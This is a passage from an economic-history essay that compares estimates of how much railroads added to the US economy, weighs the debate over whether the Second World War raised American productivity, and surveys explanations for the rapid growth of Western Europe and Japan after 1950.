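L is the population of each other county d, t is the freight cost per ton between the two counties, and P is the average price of a ton of goods. The exponent θ controls how quickly trade falls as freight gets more expensive. With a later estimate of θ at about 3 and P at about $39, a town of 100,000 people adds about 48,000 to the market access of the farm in the example above if goods go by water, and about 62,000 if there is a railroad. A new line 300 miles away can also raise a county's market access if it shortens the route to a large city.

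This also helps with the problem that companies chose their routes. Researchers can control for the track built in and around a county and use only the changes that came from distant parts of the network. The results held up fairly well under that test.

Donaldson and Hornbeck looked at the price of farmland because workers and capital can move to wherever they earn most but land can't, so its price should absorb the gain from better transport. They estimated how much land values rose with market access between 1870 and 1890, then recalculated every county's market access without the railroads. In the version published in 2016, removing the railroads lowers the total value of American farmland by 60%. All farmland together earned about $642 million a year, or 5.35% of national income, so a 60% loss equals 3.2% of national income.

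Donaldson and Hornbeck used a very different method from Fogel's and got almost the same number. Fogel offered his 2.7% as a maximum for the farm sector, whereas Donaldson and Hornbeck thought their estimate left out possible gains to consumers, other industries and invention. Their method also can't produce a large estimate, because losing every acre in the country would count as a loss of only 5.35%.

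### When expansion itself raises productivity

Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, studied manufacturing and dropped the assumption, shared by both earlier estimates and Hulten's theorem, that markets are undistorted. In such markets, cheaper freight may lead a firm to grow, but the extra output is worth no more than the extra inputs, so the only gain is the saving on transport.

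The censuses of 1860, 1870 and 1880 suggest that extra output from American factories was worth more than the inputs needed to make it. In the average county, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for each dollar of sales. Perhaps they could not borrow enough to expand, or they kept output low to hold prices up. If manufacturing in such a county grows by 10%, each $100 of sales becomes $110 and costs rise from $80 to $88. The country gains the $2 difference between the extra sales and the extra costs, even though nobody has found a better way to make anything.

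Hornbeck and Rotemberg define "aggregate productivity" as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, whereas TFP is a ratio of output to inputs. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago explains the difference with an example Hornbeck uses in class. Amy works for one minute and produces 10 units more than she costs. Sally is slower, but over an afternoon she produces 60 units more than she costs. Sally is worth more to her employer, even though Amy has the higher ratio.

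In the county data, the gains from railroads came almost entirely from expanding manufacturing rather than making it more productive. Between 1860 and 1880, manufacturing revenue rose by an extra 19% in counties whose market access rose by an extra 24% (one standard deviation). Spending rose by an extra 18% on materials, 20% on labour and 16% on capital. Because inputs and output grew together, TFP hardly changed, but the surplus of revenue over cost rose by about 20%. These counties gained more factories rather than larger ones, which is some evidence against the plant-level economies of scale in the plough example, though not against the advantages of clustering in cities.

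County comparisons can't give a national total, because some of the growth in one county moved there from elsewhere. Hornbeck and Rotemberg built a model of trade and migration between counties and removed the railroads from it. With the US population held at its actual 1890 level, aggregate productivity falls by the equivalent of 5.5% of GDP. Adding the extra transport spending that Fogel measured brings the total loss to about 8% of GDP, three times his estimate. If the population can instead shrink as people stay away from a poorer US, aggregate productivity falls by the equivalent of 27% of GDP.

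Most of the 27% comes from multiplying three numbers. Across the economy, the gap between what inputs add to sales and what they cost averages 0.132 of sales. Without railroads, input use falls by about two thirds, or 1.11 in logarithms. Total sales are 1.6 times GDP, because firms sell to each other.

$$0.132 \times 1.11 \times 1.6 \approx 0.234$$

That is a fall of 21% in ordinary percentages. The rest comes about because, without railroads, activity also shifts towards counties where the gap is smaller.

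Social saving can't be an upper bound in an economy like this. Fogel reasoned that the more freely people cut back on freight, the less they lose. But in this economy, some surplus is lost whenever high freight costs make a factory shrink, so a larger response means a larger loss. In the lecture *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, Hornbeck (2025) compares the 2.7%, 3.2% and 27% figures and concludes that social savings are "not a meaningful upper bound".

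The reliability of the 27% estimate depends mainly on the gap. With no gap, railroads would have had no effect on aggregate productivity, leaving only the direct savings of about 3%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had no detailed cost data outside manufacturing, so they assumed that farms had the same gaps as the factories in their county. If only manufacturing has gaps, the loss is 16.5%, and if capital has none, it is 20.2%. They report a 99% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 27%, but it reflects only uncertainty from sampling county industries, not from these assumptions. The censuses they used recorded materials, wages and capital, so any cost the enumerators missed, such as insurance or selling expenses, would be counted as surplus.

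The gap they need is not unusually large, however. They estimate that the gap in American manufacturing was about 0.3 in 1997, more than twice their average for the railroad era. If such gaps are real, a widely used technology today could also add more to the economy than its direct cost savings, provided it leads firms to expand.

### What the railroads are compared with

Part of the disagreement is about what Americans would have used instead of railroads. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found that even with the canals Fogel proposed, productivity would have been 23.5% lower without railroads, so the canals would have offset only 12% of the loss. Canals would have brought most farmland within 40 miles of cheap transport, but in 1890 the average farmer hauled goods only about 10 miles to a railroad. At Fogel's rate, hauling a ton of goods 40 miles by wagon cost over $9, when the goods were worth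 perhaps $39.

The loss would have been much smaller if the railroads had existed but charged twice as much, with productivity 8.7% lower. If railroad construction had stopped in 1860, productivity in 1890 would have been 15.6% lower. If it had stopped in 1880, the loss would have been only 2.6%.

The assumption about population matters even more. Hornbeck and Rotemberg ran their model with four different answers to the question of how many people would have lived in the United States in 1890 without railroads:

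| Assumed fall in population | Loss of aggregate productivity, share of GDP | Fall in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 33% |
| 33% | 14% | 22% |
| 51% | 20% | 13% |
| 66% | 27% | None |

Every row uses the same gaps, freight rates and 1890 map. If nobody leaves, the same number of workers crowd into the places that rivers can serve. Each worker has less land and pays more for goods, so wages fall by a third, but the country keeps most of its surplus. If workers can always do as well somewhere else, wages can't fall. Instead, the population shrinks, as people leave or never arrive, until the remaining land and markets can support the old wage.

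Neither extreme is believable. A population 66% smaller would have put the United States of 1890 between its actual size in 1840 and in 1870. The 33% case crudely approximates a country without immigration by removing everyone born abroad and the white American-born children of foreign parents. The 51% case assumes that people would have responded to the loss of railroads as strongly as Americans did when they moved between counties within a decade. Hornbeck and Rotemberg could not measure how immigration responded to railroads, so the choice between 14% and 20% remains a guess.

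Even the 27% counts only the surplus over the cost of inputs, so it does not measure how much smaller the economy would have been. If two thirds of the workers and materials had been missing, total output would presumably have fallen by about two thirds, while real wages, by assumption, would have stayed the same. The loss to the world would have been smaller than the loss to the United States, because the missing immigrants would have been working in Europe.

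Each of these estimates holds something fixed that would probably have changed. Fogel held shipments fixed, and the estimate in the first row of the table assumes a fixed population. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also hold each county's technical efficiency fixed, so they leave out how the absence of railroads might have changed what Americans invented. A 5.5% loss and a 27% loss can both be correct for the same railroads, so a forecaster who quotes either figure needs to state what it assumes about where people would have lived.

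## Did the Second World War cause the US postwar boom

Output per hour in American businesses grew by nearly 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, about twice as fast as over the next two decades. A popular explanation is that American factories learned to build bombers and cargo ships quickly during the Second World War, then used the same methods to make cars and refrigerators. But the war also ended the Depression, and recovery from a slump raises measured productivity even without better production methods.

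Robert Gordon, a macroeconomist at Northwestern University, gave the fullest recent version of this account in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argued that American TFP made a great leap in the second quarter of the twentieth century and that the war was perhaps its most important cause. Shipyards needed fewer and fewer hours to build each Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel, and Gordon thought the rest of manufacturing had learned in the same way. He argued that these gains lasted because "people do not forget".

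Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, argues almost the reverse. He thinks that the 1930s were the more productive decade, that the foundations of the boom were in place by 1941, and that the war diverted the economy from its earlier path.

### Measuring from a slump

Gordon measured TFP growth between census years and got about 1.8% a year for the 1930s and 3.4% for the 1940s. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, objects that 1940 was a slump year, with unemployment close to 15%. Low utilization that year makes TFP growth look lower than it was in the 1930s and higher than it was in the 1940s.

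The distortion can be large enough to produce Gordon's result by itself. Suppose technology improved by 2.4% a year throughout both decades, and each extra point of unemployment lowered measured TFP by 1%, which is roughly what Field estimated from more than a century of US data. Unemployment was about 9% in 1930, 15% in 1940 and 5% in 1950. The six-point rise over the 1930s lowers measured growth from 2.4% to 1.8% a year, and the ten-point fall over the 1940s raises it from 2.4% to 3.4%. These are Gordon's two figures, although technology in the example improved no faster after 1940 than before.

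Field instead measures TFP growth between 1929, 1941 and 1948. Unemployment was low in 1929 and 1948, and 1941 was the closest the economy came to full employment before the country fully mobilized for war. Unemployment was still 9.9% in 1941, so he also estimates what TFP would have been that year if unemployment had been 3.8%, as it was in 1948.

| Growth, % a year | Output | Inputs | TFP | TFP, allowing for slack in 1941 |
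|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–41 | 2.87 | 0.07 | 2.80 | 3.29 |
| 1941–48 | 4.3 | 1.67 | 2.63 | 1.80 |

Before the allowance for slack, TFP grew at nearly the same rate in the two periods. Gordon also measures capital differently, for example by including some that the government owned. His capital figures lower the TFP growth rate to about 2.3% in the first period and about 2.5% in the second, which puts the war years slightly ahead. Field's ranking of the 1930s first therefore depends on the allowance for slack, but a small allowance is enough. Even with Gordon's capital figures, raising 1941 TFP by 1% would put the 1930s back in front, and Field raises it by 6%.

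The choice of 1941 matters more. Output grew by only 1.64% a year from 1929 to 1940, so nearly half of the growth in the table's first row came in 1941 alone. Britain was buying American aircraft that year and the US was rearming. Field replies that barely 5% of the real defence spending of 1940 to 1945 came before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and that consumers still faced little or no rationing. Gordon's claim that TFP grew almost twice as fast in the 1940s doesn't hold when the dates change, but Field's claim that it grew almost twice as fast in the 1930s depends on treating 1941 as a peacetime year.

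### Manufacturing during and after the war

Field's best-known result concerns manufacturing, which made the munitions and so should have learned the most. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, estimates that manufacturing TFP grew by 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941 and fell by 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948. In the second period, output grew by 1.98% a year, labour input by 1.94% and capital by 6.75%. With a weight of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital,

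$$1.98 - (0.7 \times 1.94) - (0.3 \times 6.75) = -1.40$$

The capital figure includes factories that the government built and owned. Field estimates that they equaled 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32% in 1948. An earlier version, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field 2018), left them out and found a fall of 0.55% a year.

It is debatable how many of these factories were useful in peacetime. *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (Jaworski and Yang, 2025) cites estimates ranging from 15% to 75% for the share of wartime industrial investment that was reusable. If only a third of the government plant that Field counts in 1948 was useful, TFP fell by about 0.65% a year. Field thinks his capital figure is, if anything, too low, because the stock contained more and more short-lived equipment.

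Output per hour avoids this problem because calculating it doesn't require measuring capital. In Field's data, it grew by 3.22% a year in manufacturing from 1929 to 1941 and by 0.04% a year from 1941 to 1948. The size of the fall in TFP is uncertain, but an hour of factory work produced about as much in 1948 as in 1941, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting wartime gain in manufacturing productivity.

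*The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) estimates that manufacturing TFP fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945. This put it about 18% below its 1941 level in 1945, and it was still about 9% below in 1948.

Field regards the wartime figures as less certain, because about 40% of manufacturing in 1944 went into munitions, which had no market price since the government was the only buyer. He illustrates the difficulty with two heavy bombers, the B-24 and the later B-29, which cost about three times as much. If a factory switches from making 30 B-24s a month to making 10 B-29s with the same workers and machines, the change in its productivity depends on how the planes are valued. If a B-29 is worth three B-24s, productivity has not changed. If it is worth two, productivity has fallen by a third.

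Other wartime series have worse problems. The Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices were flat. By 1944, more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production was estimated from hours worked, which statisticians had marked up for assumed gains in productivity. The index is therefore not independent evidence that productivity rose.

### Why the learning did not last

Switching products disrupts production, even at an experienced firm. Rockoff (2025), in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, repeats Field's example of Ford, which made about 1.55 million cars in 1926 but 400,000 in 1927, when it retooled from the Model T to the Model A. In 1942 much of American industry switched products at once. The government stopped passenger car production that February, and carmakers melted down many of their specialised tools. Transport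 equipment other than cars, such as ships and aircraft, rose from 2.2% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 20.7% in 1944.

Manufacturers also faced shortages. Japan had cut off most of the natural rubber supply, and firms hoarded materials and often stopped production to wait for parts. Field adds that efficiency was a low priority for the government.

By 1948, transport equipment other than cars was back to 2.7% of manufacturing output. During the war, workers had become much faster at making particular products, which the country then stopped making. Field lists 21 American aircraft models with wartime production runs of more than 5,000, nearly all of which went out of production during the war or within a few years of it. Manufacturers built 18,482 B-24s but only 742 B-52s, the main heavy bomber of the following decades. Eighteen shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, and no yard has needed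 to build so many identical ships since. Most of the machine tools could do only one job, and firms scrapped most of them when they returned to civilian work.

The war did leave behind useful industry and infrastructure. Aluminium capacity increased sevenfold, synthetic rubber became a large industry, and two new pipelines carried oil from Texas to the East Coast. But the war also delayed civilian investment. Public capital such as roads, bridges and water systems grew by 4.17% a year from 1929 to 1941 and by 0.15% a year from 1941 to 1948. Builders started 533,200 private houses in 1941 and 114,600 in 1944. Some of the boom after 1948 was probably work the war had postponed.

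TFP in the private economy outside farming still rose by about 1.3% a year from 1941 to 1948 in Field's sector data. Most of the gain came from shops, wholesalers, railroads and utilities, which had been short of new equipment during the war. Manufacturing subtracted 0.2 points. Its TFP then grew by 1.49% a year from 1949 to 1973, which was less than half the rate of the 1930s and below the average for the private economy. If methods from the munitions factories had driven the postwar boom, manufacturing should have led it.

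### Evidence that the war did raise productivity

Several studies of plants, patents and counties have found large gains from wartime spending. The most detailed, *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023), uses monthly reports from 61 aircraft plants making 83 models. Between 1942 and the peak of production, the number of aircraft built each month rose about 3.5 times while hours and factory space rose about 2.5 times, so total factor productivity increased by roughly 35%. The gain is much larger if output is measured by weight, since aircraft were getting bigger.

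Earlier economists plotted each plant's productivity against its accumulated output and called the slope a learning curve. Ilzetzki shows that plants with more accumulated output had already been more productive the year before. The military gave more orders to plants that could deliver, so some of the apparent learning came from productive plants getting more work.

To get around this, he predicted each plant's orders from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. When the military wanted more bombers, every bomber plant got more orders, whatever its own efficiency. He found that a 1% increase in demand raised TFP by about a third of a percent within a year. At that rate, a plant whose orders doubled would have become about a quarter more productive. The gains were about twice as large in plants that used their capital most heavily at the start. These plants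 moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines, passed work to subcontractors and limited absenteeism better. They were also the only plants where large wartime output led to more patents in the following decade, which is the best sign in his data that the gains outlasted the war.

The government also funded wartime research on radar, penicillin and much else through the Office of Scientific Research and Development. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, traced all the inventions the office supported and found that its funding led to clusters of technology across the country. High-tech employment and the number of new firms grew with them, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s.

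This is a harder case for Field than the shipyards, because knowledge of electronics did not become useless in 1945. Comparing TFP in 1941 and 1948 would also miss any benefit that took twenty years to arrive. But the comparison of clusters doesn't measure the country's overall gain, since researchers drawn to one place or subject had to leave another.

A third group of studies looks at where the government built its factories. It put some of them away from the big cities for security, which gives economists a fairly good natural experiment. *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2020) compared counties that received a plant for reasons specific to the war with counties that had looked similar in 1930. Manufacturing employment rose by 30% and production wages by 10% in the counties with plants, and both were still higher in 2000.

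However, *World War II and the Industrialization of the American South* (Jaworski, 2017) found that Southern counties with more wartime investment did not grow faster afterwards.

### How plants can improve while the average falls

These results are consistent with Field's. Suppose a worker makes $100 worth of cars a day in 1941. The factory converts to bombers, and in 1942 the same worker makes $50 worth of bombers a day. By 1944 this has risen 60%, to $80. The factory returns to cars in 1946 and, after some retooling, the worker makes $100 worth a day again in 1948. An economist using only the bomber records would find rapid learning, even though the worker produces no more in 1948 than in 1941. The bomber records miss the initial $50 drop because they begin after the switch.

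Ilzetzki's method also can't produce a national total. He compares plants with each other in the same month, so his estimates leave out anything that happened to all of them at once. That includes both shortages that slowed every plant and lessons that one plant passed to the rest, so the estimates could miss either losses or gains.

Comparisons between counties have the same weakness here as they did for railroads, since some of the workers and firms came from elsewhere. Jaworski and Yang addressed this with a model of trade and migration between nearly all US counties. They first estimated that a new war plant raised a county's manufacturing productivity by about 10%, after controlling for how industrial the county was before the war. Without that control, they estimated a fall of about 20%. When they removed the plants from the model, national welfare, meaning the value of what people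 could consume over time, was only 0.58% lower.

The national figure is small mainly because the plants affected a small part of the economy. By Hulten's theorem, a gain of about 12% in industries that make up 5% of national output adds 0.6%, or about 0.02 percentage points a year over the 25 years of the boom. The true figure could be higher, because the model leaves out investment and invention, so a war plant can't lead to new products. But Jaworski and Yang got similar results when they switched off trade, migration or the advantages of clustering. Bartelme, Li and Velasquez also found limited national effects, using a model in which a burst of spending could permanently move a county onto a better path.

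### Did America prosper because its rivals lay in ruins?

Another popular explanation for the boom is that the war destroyed America's foreign competition. In 1948 Germany and Japan were in ruins and Britain had sold much of its overseas wealth, while American factories were intact. Field (2018) describes how natural it was to link America's wartime output with its lead over other countries, but calls the link a mirage.

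US exports were too small for the destruction of foreign factories to explain much of the postwar boom. They were between about 4% and 7% of GDP throughout it. If they were 5%, and half of them existed only because foreign factories had been bombed, losing all of those sales would have lowered GDP by 2.5% if the workers had found no other work. Most of them would have found other work, so the actual loss would have been a fraction of that. By comparison, real GDP grew to roughly two and a half times its 1948 level by 1973.

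The timing also counts against the idea that the destruction of foreign industry caused the boom. American firms had the least competition in the late 1940s, and their advantage shrank as Western Europe and Japan recovered. That would have raised US output in 1948 and slowed its growth afterwards. Instead, the US grew quickly for 25 years while its rivals grew faster and took a growing share of world manufactured exports. Poorer countries could also afford fewer American goods, and the US government paid for some of the early exports itself through the Marshall Plan. The destruction helps explain why the US was so far ahead of other countries in 1948, but not why it grew.

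### What the 2025 symposium settled

In 2025 the journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Field's 2022 book about mobilization. The contributors broadly accepted his main finding, that manufacturing productivity fell. Rockoff, who had grown up with the production-miracle story, called the estimates careful and the result surprising. Vincent Geloso added supporting data from Canada. Other mobilizations provide similar evidence. A 1946 government study found that output per hour in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after the postwar military build-ups.

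Gordon did not contribute to the symposium, and Field reports that Gordon remains unconvinced. Peter Meyer raised two measurement problems. A machine's value can differ from the service it provides in a year, and the wartime workforce included more people without factory experience. Field did not adjust for the inexperienced workers and doubts that they matter much, since experience making cars was worth less in a bomber plant. *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to the symposium, calls for tests on other war economies and predicts that the American case will not prove unusual.

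Rockoff suggested that success in the war may have made engineers more confident and managers readier to pay for research, a benefit that might not show up in productivity figures for years. His evidence is the patent record of his father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board. His father averaged 0.8 successful patent filings a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. None of the later patents seemed to use anything learned in the war, and Rockoff thinks the growth of his father's company is the likelier cause of the increase. Field answered that overconfidence after 1945 may also have led to the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. Nobody has found a way to measure either effect.

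Field also argues that even if factories became more efficient during the war, they soon stopped making the goods on which they had learned. This makes part of the dispute unnecessary. The argument is strong for bombers and Liberty ships but weaker for wartime research, which the symposium did not examine closely.

How much the war reduced productivity is also still uncertain, because it depends on how fast manufacturing productivity would have grown in peacetime. Field assumes it would have kept growing at its 1930s rate, in which case manufacturing TFP in 1948 was about 27% lower than it would have been without the war. But manufacturing TFP growth had already slowed from about 5% a year in the 1920s to about 3% in the 1930s. If it had slowed further in the 1940s, to the 1.49% a year it averaged after 1949, the shortfall would be about 18%.

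## Why Western Europe and Japan grew so fast after 1950

The United States boomed after the war, but output per hour grew faster in most other rich countries. Crafts and Woltjer give growth accounts for five of them from 1950 to 1974:

| % a year | Output per hour | Capital deepening | Education | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Britain | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
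| France | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| West Germany | 5.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Japan | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

At these rates, output per hour over 24 years almost doubles in the United States, nearly quadruples in West Germany and rises fivefold in Japan.

Western Europe and Japan were learning from American industry, the most productive in the world, so their TFP growth should not be equated with new technology. TFP grew more than twice as fast in Japan as in the United States. It grew only a third as fast in Britain as in France, although British firms could use the same new inventions. Within Western Europe, the countries that were poorest in 1950 tended to grow fastest, with output per hour growing by 6.7% a year in Italy and 5.9% in Spain.

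Economists have therefore looked for reasons why poor or damaged economies might grow faster than the leader. The main candidates are the adoption of American technology, recovery from the war, the movement of workers off farms, and new institutions, including those that came with American aid.

### Copying the leader

A country far behind the leader can buy or copy in a few years what the leader took decades to work out. Moses Abramovitz argued in 1986 that only some countries can do this. He and Paul David later named two conditions for catching up. Social capability is a country's ability to absorb new methods, which depends on education, business organisation and the incentives its policies create. Technological congruence is how well the leader's methods suit the follower. Expensive labour-saving machinery, for example, doesn't pay where labour is cheap. Abramovitz and David thought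 Europe was weak on both counts before the war and much stronger by the 1950s.

The simplest test is whether poor countries grow faster than rich ones. William Baumol compared 16 countries in 1986 and found that those with the lowest output per hour in 1870 had grown fastest over the following century. Kelly (2025), in *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, recounts Bradford DeLong's objection that all 16 countries were rich by the end of the period, so the sample left out any country that had started poor and stayed poor. Japan was the poorest of the 16 in 1870, and many countries that were richer at the time never caught up. When DeLong instead chose 22 countries by their income in 1870, the poorer ones no longer tended to catch up.

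Catching up is therefore not automatic, and being behind can't by itself explain why Europe grew so fast after 1950. Barry Eichengreen, an economic historian at Berkeley, found that after allowing for each country's starting point, European growth was still 50% faster from 1950 to 1973 than it was afterward.

Michal Jerzmanowski tried in 2007 to measure what kind of gap the followers had to close. He drew a frontier through the countries that got the most output from each combination of inputs. A country's efficiency is its output as a share of what the frontier shows to be possible with the same inputs. Its technology score compares the frontier at the country's own mix of inputs with the frontier at the American mix, because the best methods for an economy with few machines may be less productive than the best methods for one with many. Multiplying the two scores gives TFP relative to the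 United States. These are some of his results for 1960, as Crafts and Woltjer report them:

| 1960, United States = 1.00 | TFP | Efficiency | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.77 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| France | 0.72 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Italy | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Belgium | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| Spain | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Greece | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Efficiency accounted for the whole gap in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, and for about two thirds of it even in Spain. Methods suited to Western European conditions already existed, but producers there were getting less out of them than they could. By 1985 these countries had closed much of the efficiency gap, which accounts for a good part of their catch-up.

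This is strong evidence against a burst of invention, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the other explanations, because inexperience with American methods, too many people on farms, broken supply lines and protected firms would all lower a country's efficiency score. The published list also omits West Germany, Britain and Japan. Estimates of this kind tend to make countries look too efficient, because if no country in the sample uses a particular mix of inputs well, the estimated frontier at that mix is too low. Europe's shortfall in 1960 may therefore have been larger than the table shows. The economist Growiec reduced this bias for later decades by adding data on individual US states.

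### Recovering from the war

The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy argued around 1970 that recovery from a war lasts much longer than it seems to. In his view, an economy's potential depends on its workers' skills and knowledge, which keep growing even during the war. Suppose potential output per head grows by 2% a year. An economy that stood at 100 in 1938 has a potential of about 127 in 1950. If it has only just got back to 100, it seems to have recovered but is still a fifth below its potential. If it closes the gap by 1960, it grows by about 4.5% a year in the 1950s and then slows to 2%.

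Jánossy had seen planners make this mistake. Hungary regained its prewar output in 1949 and kept growing quickly, so the planners took fast growth to be normal under socialism and set their targets accordingly, but growth slowed from 1952.

Industrial capital grew by 20% in Germany and 30% in Italy between 1936 and 1945 despite the bombing, according to a VoxEU column by the economic historian Tamás Vonyó. The war did more harm to the links between workers, suppliers and factories. Bombing had wrecked city housing, leaving millions of Germans stuck in the countryside while urban factories ran short of workers. The division of Germany then cut firms off from their suppliers and customers. Growth accountants would record replacing destroyed machines as capital deepening, but restoring these links raises output with little new capital, so they record the gain as TFP.

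A shortage of capital alone also does not explain Japan's rapid growth. Robert King and Sergio Rebelo calculated in 1993 that if Japan had been as short of capital as its low postwar income implied, its real interest rate would have been around 500% in the standard growth model.

In *Understanding West German economic growth in the 1950s*, Eichengreen and Ritschl (2009) estimated that West German TFP fell by 69% just after the war, compared with 12% in Britain. They concluded that this shock and its aftermath contributed more to West German growth in the 1950s than either catch-up or the movement of workers off farms. In *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, Crafts (2018) infers from their discussion that reconstruction may have supplied as much as 3.5 percentage points of West Germany's 5.4% annual TFP growth between 1950 and 1960.

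The effect of reconstruction is harder to measure across a group of countries than in a single one. Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, studied the members of the OECD, mostly rich market economies, over several periods. He found that reconstruction explained most of the core industrial countries' growth rates in the 1950s and 1960s, and most of the differences between them. In the poorer countries at the edge of the group, the shift to modern industries mattered more. Vonyó argues that the golden age ended when reconstruction was complete.

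To estimate how much recovery each country had left, Vonyó projected its output without the war by extending a line through the peaks of 1920 to 1938. Kelly objects that the crises of those years distort the line so badly that for some countries it predicts stagnation or decline after the war. When Kelly reran the regression with the trend of 1870 to 1914 as the baseline, Vonyó's result reversed, and the share of workers on farms became the most significant variable. Kelly had to rebuild the data because the original series were no longer available, so the change of baseline may not be the only reason for the reversal.

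Recovery to an old trend also can't carry a country above that trend. Crafts and Mills, in *Europe's Golden Age*, studied 17 countries and found that late-twentieth-century incomes in all but one Western European country were higher than the pre-1914 trend predicted. They attribute the rapid growth of 1951 to 1973 to both catch-up and reconstruction. A follower of Jánossy could answer that the trend had become steeper as education spread, but then education or something else must explain the extra growth.

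### Leaving the farm

Temin (2002) argued in *The Golden Age of European growth reconsidered* that thirty years of war and depression had interrupted Europe's industrialisation and left too many people in farming. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea (2008) report in *A Quantitative Exploration of the Golden Age of European Growth* that 42% of Italian workers and 36% of French workers were in agriculture in 1948, compared with 13% in the United States and 5% in Britain. By 1973 the Italian share had fallen to 17% and the French share to 12%.

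Suppose a farm worker produces half as much as a worker in the rest of the economy. If the share of workers on farms falls from 36% to 12%, average output per worker rises by about 15%, or 0.55% a year over 25 years, even if nobody gets better at any job.

Bart van Ark divided each economy into ten sectors and estimated that workers moving between sectors added 1.4 points a year to growth in Italy, 1.2 in Spain and 0.9 in West Germany during the golden age. Other estimates for West Germany range from 0.65 points in the 1950s (Jonathan Temple) to 1.2 (Temin). Temple suspected that Temin's figure was too high because countries with many farmers are also behind in other ways, and a regression can't easily separate the effect of having many farmers from the effects of being behind in those other ways.

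Estimates of how much structural change contributed to growth differ partly because they treat surplus labour differently. If ten people on a farm grow 100 sacks of wheat and four leave without reducing the harvest, output per farmer rises from 10 sacks to almost 17. The usual method counts this as progress in farming. Stephen Broadberry proposed crediting most of it to the workers' move out of farming, and for Spain from 1950 to 1974 his method raises the estimated contribution of structural change from 0.6 points a year to 2.4. Crafts and Woltjer think some correction is probably right but that there is no definitive way to make it.

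The farm explanation can account for part of Britain's slow growth, because Britain had few farm workers left to move to other jobs. Nicholas Kaldor called this "premature maturity" in 1966. It explains why Britain's lead would shrink, but not why many European countries overtook Britain in these years (Crafts 2011), so British policy probably contributed too.

### American aid and new institutions

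De Long and Eichengreen (1991) show in *The Marshall Plan* that the plan's aid was too small to explain Western Europe's recovery, though popular histories often credit it. The United States transferred about $13 billion to Western Europe between 1948 and 1951, less than 3% of the recipients' national income. De Long and Eichengreen estimate that the aid raised investment by about 1% of national income, which would have added half a percentage point a year to growth and left incomes about 2% higher by 1951.

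American aid did not rebuild the railways either, which were carrying almost as much freight at the end of 1946 as in 1938. It did pay for imports of coal, which was scarce. But even if half of the economy had depended on coal and found no substitute, losing the American supplies would have cut output by at most 3%.

De Long and Eichengreen think the Marshall Plan mattered because of its conditions. To get the money, governments had to balance their budgets, lift price controls and open up to trade, and the aid made these steps less painful. They compare Europe with Argentina, which was about as rich as continental Europe in 1950 but kept rationing imports and holding down farm prices. By 1960 its income per head was below Italy's and less than two thirds of France's. A single country is weak evidence, and they concede that the effect of the conditions is hard to quantify.

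In 1950, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland had incomes similar to Southern Europe's. Crafts and Woltjer cite an estimate that communist countries grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than their starting incomes would predict. Vonyó attributes most of this shortfall to low investment and the loss of workers through war, genocide and expulsion. Poland and Czechoslovakia did not regain their prewar populations until the 1960s.

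In Eichengreen's account, unions limited their wage demands and firms invested the profits, so net investment rates in the 1950s and 1960s were almost twice as high as before or after. Mancur Olson argued instead that the war broke up the lobbies and cartels that hold back growth. Eichengreen and Ritschl found little support for this theory in West Germany, where many of the old arrangements soon returned.

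### Why the contributions can't simply be added

Published estimates of the sources of West Germany's growth add up to more than the growth itself. They attribute 3.5 points a year to reconstruction, 0.9 to workers leaving farms, and 1.7 to new technology at the American rate. That makes 6.1 points, even without catch-up and institutions, but TFP grew by only 5.4% a year in the 1950s. The estimates come from different studies and slightly different periods, but that is not the main reason for the discrepancy.

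Researchers use the same facts as evidence for different causes. West Germany was much poorer than the United States in 1950, partly because of the war, so its low income reflects both how much technology it could copy and how much it had to rebuild. Poorer countries also had a larger share of their workers in farming. A regression with only a couple of dozen countries can't reliably separate variables that are so closely correlated.

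The causes also depended on one another, as new capital and new methods did in Solow's data. For example, an economy with 30 farm workers who each produce $50 a day and 70 factory workers who each produce $100 has a daily output of $8,500. If 20 farm workers move to factories, output rises by $1,000. If instead the factories adopt American methods that raise output per worker to $150, output rises by $3,500. If both happen, output rises by $5,500, which is $1,000 more than the two separate gains combined. The extra $1,000 comes from former farm workers using American methods, so it depends on both causes.

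Alvarez-Cuadrado and Pintea built a model of five continental economies that allows for such interactions. They switched off one cause at a time and measured how much growth fell:

| Points of growth a year | 1948–60 | 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | about 1.75 | under 0.75 |
| Leaving the farms | about 1 | about 1 |
| Marshall Plan | up to 0.25, until 1951 | none |
| Common Market | none | about 0.1 to 0.25 |

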